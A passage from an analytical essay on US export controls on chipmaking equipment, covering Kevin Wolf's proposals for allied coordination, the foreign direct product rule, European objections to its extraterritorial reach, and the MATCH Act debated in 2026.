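Some of Wolf's critics had argued that such arrangements were enough. They said that countries' interests change quickly, so separate deals for each technology and target are better. In 2023 Wolf accepted such deals as a short-term solution but said that a permanent regime could deal with all the problems the old regimes could not, and could adapt as its members worked together.

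By May 2024 Wolf had moved some way towards the critics. He called the informal approach a victory for BIS and said it was probably easier for most allies to carry out than a new regime. He still recommended the regime, but now allowed that it might be an ad hoc group of Wassenaar members. His original case is supported by the fact that the informal approach stays within Wassenaar's mandate, so it can produce longer lists of goods but not the controls on services, end uses and end users that were missing from the 2023 deal.

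### What Washington could offer

Allies lose sales when they adopt these controls and are more exposed than the United States to Chinese retaliation. In 2023, Wolf criticised the Biden administration for not publicly discussing any benefits to offset this. In 2024, he gave the commission 16 ideas but warned that most were "probably bad ideas for other reasons". He wanted to start a discussion among people who knew more than he did about trade, procurement and immigration.

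One of Wolf's ideas builds on AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. The United States has removed most dual-use export controls on trade with Australia and Britain, which are making their own systems comparable to the American one. Wolf suggested similar treatment for other close allies that adopt the full set of new controls. An export from such a country would then be treated much like an export from the United States.

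Wolf also proposed guaranteeing allies access to critical minerals and helping them stockpile those that China might withhold. He suggested lower US tariffs on the types of goods affected by the controls, and priority for G7 membership, which he thought would interest South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands. The minerals proposal most directly addresses allies' fears. The offer of G7 membership is weaker because Washington cannot grant it alone.

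One item on the list was closer to a threat. The United States and the countries that had already acted could keep requiring licences for the newly controlled goods, even for exports to close allies, until those allies adopted the same controls. For example, a German laboratory might have to wait for a licence to buy an American cooling system for a quantum computer until Germany controlled such systems too. This is much milder than using the foreign direct product rule against an ally, because it restricts what the ally can buy from participating countries but not what it sells to China.

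### Turning away from allied forums

Washington moved away from this kind of patient negotiation in 2025. On March 27 Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, said he intended to avoid time-consuming formal talks with allies and instead tell them what restrictions he wanted, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Democratic Lawmakers Fear BIS Will Harm Export Controls by Cutting Consultations* (2025). He also wanted less involvement in the Wassenaar Arrangement and the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating policy with Europe.

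Kessler had a point about speed. CEPA's *Export Controls the Keys to Forging a Transatlantic Tech Shield* says the EU takes about a year to update its control list, while some American controls take effect as soon as BIS releases them.

In a letter of April 9, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) expressed "deep concern" about the reports. Export Compliance Daily's *Democrats Probing BIS Plan to Pivot Away From Export Control Forums* describes a May 27 letter to the commerce secretary in which congressional Democrats Meeks and Lofgren warned that allies would increasingly hedge towards China if the United States acted alone or tried to bully them. They also said that tariff threats had already pushed the EU to resume talks with Beijing.

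Much of the letter resembles Wolf's testimony. Meeks and Lofgren wanted small coalitions of the countries that dominate each technology, with South Korea and Taiwan joining the group on chips. They wanted the foreign direct product rule used only as a last resort, because overuse could lead foreign companies to drop American suppliers. They gave the department until June 5 to explain its policy on the forums. BIS did not respond to a request for comment on the letter.

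In July, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP argued that giving up controls on AI chips for short-term trade benefits would undermine American work with allies. Wolf had made a related point in 2024, when he said that no ally would adopt a control just to help American industry. Allies are also less likely to accept that a control is essential to security if Washington is willing to trade it away.

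Congress has since considered both persuading and pressuring allies. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the STRIDE Act, which would require the State Department to work with allies on matching controls across the chip supply chain, close to what Wolf had recommended. Just Security supports the bill and calls for it to lead to a "CoCom 2.0" that would start with chipmaking equipment and include the Netherlands, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. The administration has also used trade terms as an incentive. A US-Taiwan trade agreement gives Taiwan better access to the American market and requires it to write the foreign direct product rule into its own export regulations.

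The committee advanced the MATCH Act at the same time. This bill would give allies a deadline to adopt comparable controls on chipmaking equipment and its servicing, after which the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to their companies. The deadline was 240 days in the version Just Security described in July 2026, and 150 days according to *Roundup* (2026), a late-November report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. By then the bill had been linked to the annual US defence bill, which the Dutch trade minister said made its adoption much more likely. The Dutch government thinks the bill goes too far, according to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026).

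The MATCH Act could close the gap in servicing that Wolf identified in 2023. But he told the commission in 2024 that allied controls could not come solely from "diplomatic leverage and arm-twisting", and that allies had to believe the controls served their own security.

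## Allied objections to US reach, and the rule as a threat

Wolf told the commission in 2024 that most of the foreign officials, businesspeople and academics he meets at export control conferences do not believe the controls serve their own security. He said the exceptions were a few officials from close allies. He admitted that he was generalising from the people who attend such events, and that American officials probably have franker conversations in private. European ministers have since made several of the same objections in public, because Congress is considering a bill that would apply US law to their countries' companies.

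### Civilian chips and weapons

One of Wolf's questioners asked what 128-layer NAND, a type of memory chip, had to do with a nuclear weapon. Another told him, "North Korea is a threat. China is a market." Both were thinking only of classical, weapons-related controls.

Wolf replies that the United States is controlling "the thing to make the thing to make the thing" that would give China's military an advantage. He tells his audience that their own country's fighter jets and electronic warfare systems might have to face China's. He adds that China has an open policy of using civilian technology to modernise its armed forces, called "military-civil fusion". BIS made the same argument in a 2024 rule on chipmaking equipment, noting that Chinese state media had called chips the "main battlefield" of that policy.

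Most listeners tell Wolf that his explanation helps them understand American motives better, though that doesn't mean they agree. His reasoning also has no obvious limit, since a chip factory needs clean water and air conditioning too. Wolf says the rules cover only the most important technologies, because regulating everything would be impossible and counterproductive. He concedes that whether officials have chosen the right technologies is a separate question. He also thinks it is fair to complain that Washington talks too much about China when other problems, particularly human rights abuses, call for controls in many countries.

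### Suspicion of American motives

Because the goods are civilian, many of the people Wolf meets assume Washington has another reason for controlling them. Most say it wants to give American companies an economic advantage. Others think it wants leverage in its wider rivalry with China.

Wolf says that, as a lawyer for many American companies, he can confirm that the controls are "decidedly not" meant to help them. His clients have an interest in allies believing this, but the October 2022 rules support his claim, because they stopped American companies from making sales that their foreign competitors could still make.

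That defence is weaker once Washington asks allies to match its controls, because American companies then stand to gain. The bill now before Congress lists "a level global playing field" among its aims. A version from June 2026 would bar the Commerce Department from giving allies extra time if doing so harmed the "technology leadership" of American companies relative to allied ones. A Dutch official could reasonably read that as commercial protection.

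Some of the people Wolf meets understand the American case but keep quiet because they think US-only controls help their own country's companies. Wolf has no answer to this because he criticizes unilateral controls on the same grounds. It also suggests why an ally might be slow to match US controls even if its officials accept the security argument.

### Retaliation and the Chinese market

Wolf concedes the most to allies on Chinese retaliation. He told the commission that everyone should sympathise with them on this point. Others told him that no ally would ever accept the full set of controls because the Chinese market is so large.

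The Dutch toolmaker ASML earned nearly a third of its 2025 revenue in China, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). A new bill, the MATCH Act, puts up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

On April 7, 2026, China's State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign extraterritorial measures that break international law and harm Chinese interests, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by the state-run People's Daily Online. A European company that stopped servicing Chinese machines on Washington's orders might then have to defy either Washington or Beijing. Wolf raised a version of this problem in 2024, when he asked for a public report on how Chinese laws, including earlier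 rules against foreign extraterritorial legislation, affected companies' ability to comply with export controls.

People also told Wolf that Washington's openness about its goals had only made China develop the technology faster. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued similarly in October 2026 that limits on sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own tools sooner. But Dassen has sales to protect, and China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls.

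### Whether a state may regulate sales abroad

The Dutch government's main objection is that each country has the right to set its own export rules. Its foreign ministry told POLITICO that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reported.

International law generally lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its own citizens and companies do anywhere. A Dutch company selling a Dutch machine to a Chinese factory falls into neither category for the United States, which therefore needs another basis for regulating the sale. One possible basis is the "protective principle", which lets a state punish foreigners for acts abroad that threaten its security, such as spying or counterfeiting its currency. Another is the "effects" principle, which covers conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. Defenders of the foreign direct product rule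 can also argue that companies that choose to use American technology accept the conditions attached to it.

European governments fought with Washington over the reach of US export controls in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop companies in Europe from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that the measure broke international law. In a related case, a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver seismic sensors bound for the Soviet Union, despite the US embargo. The court found that neither the company's nationality, the protective principle nor the effects principle justified applying American law. Washington lifted the pipeline controls in November 1982.

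The security argument is stronger for advanced chips than it was for a gas pipeline, because the chips can help design weapons and run military AI. But it weakens with each step back along the supply chain. Selling a machine that etches memory chips threatens security much less directly than spying does. Wolf's "thing to make the thing" explains why a government would want to control that machine, but it also shows that the case for controlling a foreigner's sale of it rests on an indirect threat.

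The rule's reach is also disputed under American law. US courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. The 2018 export control law covers items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" and plainly reaches some foreign sales, but it leaves BIS broad discretion to decide how much American involvement brings an item under that jurisdiction. Critics can argue that a single American inspection machine in a Taiwanese factory is too little. Courts may never settle the question, because the law exempts BIS's export control decisions from most ordinary judicial review.

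If Congress told the agencies to claim jurisdiction over allied machines, as the new bill does, most of the domestic objection would disappear, but the international one would remain. A foreign company with American suppliers or customers may comply whatever the legal merits, because BIS can cut off that trade.

### The December 2024 equipment rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) showed how far Washington was then willing to go with allies. It created foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment going to certain destinations, including China, and to certain organisations on the Entity List. The bureau marked those organisations with a new "footnote 5", as it had marked Huawei with footnote 1. The rule took effect on December 2, 2024, and companies had until December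 31 to comply with its main provisions.

The new rules cover foreign machines if US technology, software or tools were used to make them, or are needed to make an essential component they contain, such as a chip. BIS thus adopted much of the reasoning that the House Select Committee on the CCP later wanted to apply to every foreign tool.

Suppose a Dutch company builds a deposition machine of a type the rule covers and sells it to a Chinese chip factory with a footnote 5 designation. The machine contains no American parts, but its controller uses a chip that a Taiwanese factory made with American tools. The rule would reach the sale because the chip satisfies the test for inputs and the designation makes the buyer a target.

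But the Netherlands is one of the 33 exempt countries, so the Dutch company does not need an American licence under this rule to ship the machine from there. It has to check only Dutch law. If the machine is on the Dutch control list, the Dutch government decides whether to allow the sale. If it is not, and no Dutch end-user restriction applies, the company can ship it.

Without the exemption, the same company would need a licence from BIS and could not lawfully ship the machine if BIS refused. The same would be true if it built and shipped the machine from a country outside the 33. The machine, the chip and the buyer would be identical in each case, so the exemption is a political choice to leave these decisions to allied governments, and Washington can withdraw it.

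### What the MATCH Act would do

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act less than three weeks after its introduction on April 2, 2026. The bill has 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics page *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

As drafted for introduction, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would give the Commerce and State departments 60 days to list the equipment and Chinese factories to be controlled. The equipment would include every immersion lithography machine, whatever its performance, and other tools that China cannot yet make in large numbers at a comparable standard. American diplomats would immediately ask allies to block sales of this equipment to all of China and to stop supplying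 and servicing the listed factories.

After 150 days, the departments would have to certify that every allied country that makes such equipment had adopted these controls or others with the same practical effect. If they could not, they would have to impose American controls on the countries that had not acted. They could do this by claiming jurisdiction over the machines directly or by restricting what allied companies do with essential American components, such as Cymer's light sources.

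The fallback goes beyond the existing foreign direct product rules. It would cover any foreign-made item with even a trace of controlled American content. It would also cover any item containing a chip, on the presumption that someone used American technology, software or equipment to design or make that chip. Wolf suggested a very similar presumption in a 2024 footnote, although his was for the targets of the existing rules. Read literally, the fallback would stop a Dutch company from sending a listed factory a coffee machine with an electronic timer.

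The bill would let the departments extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to adopt the controls. They could lift the American controls once the ally had adopted its own, but would have to reimpose them if the ally later weakened its controls. Non-Chinese companies' existing factories in China, such as Samsung's, would be exempt from the main restrictions. The law would expire after five years.

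By June the proposal had softened. Congressman Michael Baumgartner's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version offered for the House defence bill, gave allies 240 days, with a possible 60-day extension. It replaced a policy of denying licences with a presumption of denial, which leaves applicants some chance of persuading the agencies. Servicing would need a licence, but officials would no longer have to refuse one. The amendment also dropped a list of Chinese companies from the bill's opening findings and required the agencies to consult allies when choosing which equipment to control.

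The June text is more explicit about exemptions, though, and lists removing allies' existing ones as one way to impose the controls. The Dutch deposition machine would then lose the protection of the December 2024 rule and need a licence from Washington.

Reports in November still described a 150-day deadline, so the final terms depend on the text that Congress attaches to the defence bill. The length of the deadline matters because laws take time to change even when governments agree. After the informal deal of January 2023, Japan took about six months to start enforcing its controls and the Netherlands took more than seven. A 150-day deadline is shorter than both, and this time the allies have not agreed.

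### Allied and industry reactions

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which drew on reporting by POLITICO. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards. He offered closer coordination with Washington "on an equal footing".

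Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reported that Šefčovič also called the EU's controls "effective" and said there was "no leakage". Even if companies are following European rules, Washington's complaint is largely about what those rules allow. ASML, for example, can service an immersion machine in a Chinese factory without breaking Dutch law.

The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" on December 2 and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026). Standing beside him, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure, though he did not mention the United States. The Dutch parliament also argued in a letter to Congress that Washington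 risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

The German company Zeiss, one of ASML's main suppliers, warned of a disproportionate burden on European high-tech companies and of disruption to chip supply chains. Zeiss has reason to worry, because the June text lists optics and lasers among the components that the agencies must consider controlling.

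Congress had not passed the bill by December 5, 2026. Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), a report from the Dutch news agency ANP, reported that a vote was expected in mid-December and that the chance of rejection was close to zero as long as the bill remained tied to the defence budget.

### Arm-twisting by statute

Wolf testified in May 2024, before either measure existed, so we can only infer how his view applies to them. He objected to relying "solely" on arm-twisting. That leaves room for some pressure, such as his own idea of requiring licences for exports to allies that had not matched the controls.

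The December 2024 rule fits this view fairly well. It claims broad jurisdiction but leaves allied governments in charge of their own companies' exports. Its weakness, by Wolf's standards, is that the exemption does not require those governments to restrict the same Chinese factories, so the imbalance between American and allied companies can continue.

The MATCH Act would address that imbalance. It covers services, end uses and end users, the three areas missing from the 2023 deal, and requires officials to assess incentives for allies. The June version even says that nothing in it directs the agencies to adopt controls that allies do not match in practice. Wolf has asked for most of this, but he wanted a full-time envoy to persuade the allies, while the bill allows a few months for diplomacy and fixes the outcome in advance.

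Some evidence suggests that pressure of this kind can work. When the Netherlands put certain lithography machines on its own control list in 2024, it freed them from BIS's zero de minimis threshold and kept licensing decisions for itself. But the Dutch may have acted for their own reasons, and that case involved a few types of machine, whereas the MATCH Act covers much of an industry and its servicing.

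Even if the threat produced matching laws, an unconvinced government could apply them half-heartedly. It could read the list of controlled items narrowly or spend little on catching companies that evade the rules. The bill would bring back the American controls if an ally weakened its own, so US officials would have to keep checking how the Dutch and Japanese governments run their licensing systems. Wolf's approach, if it succeeded, would need less monitoring because an ally that believed in the controls would have its own reasons to enforce them. But he has not said what Washington should do if an ally hears the argument and still refuses.
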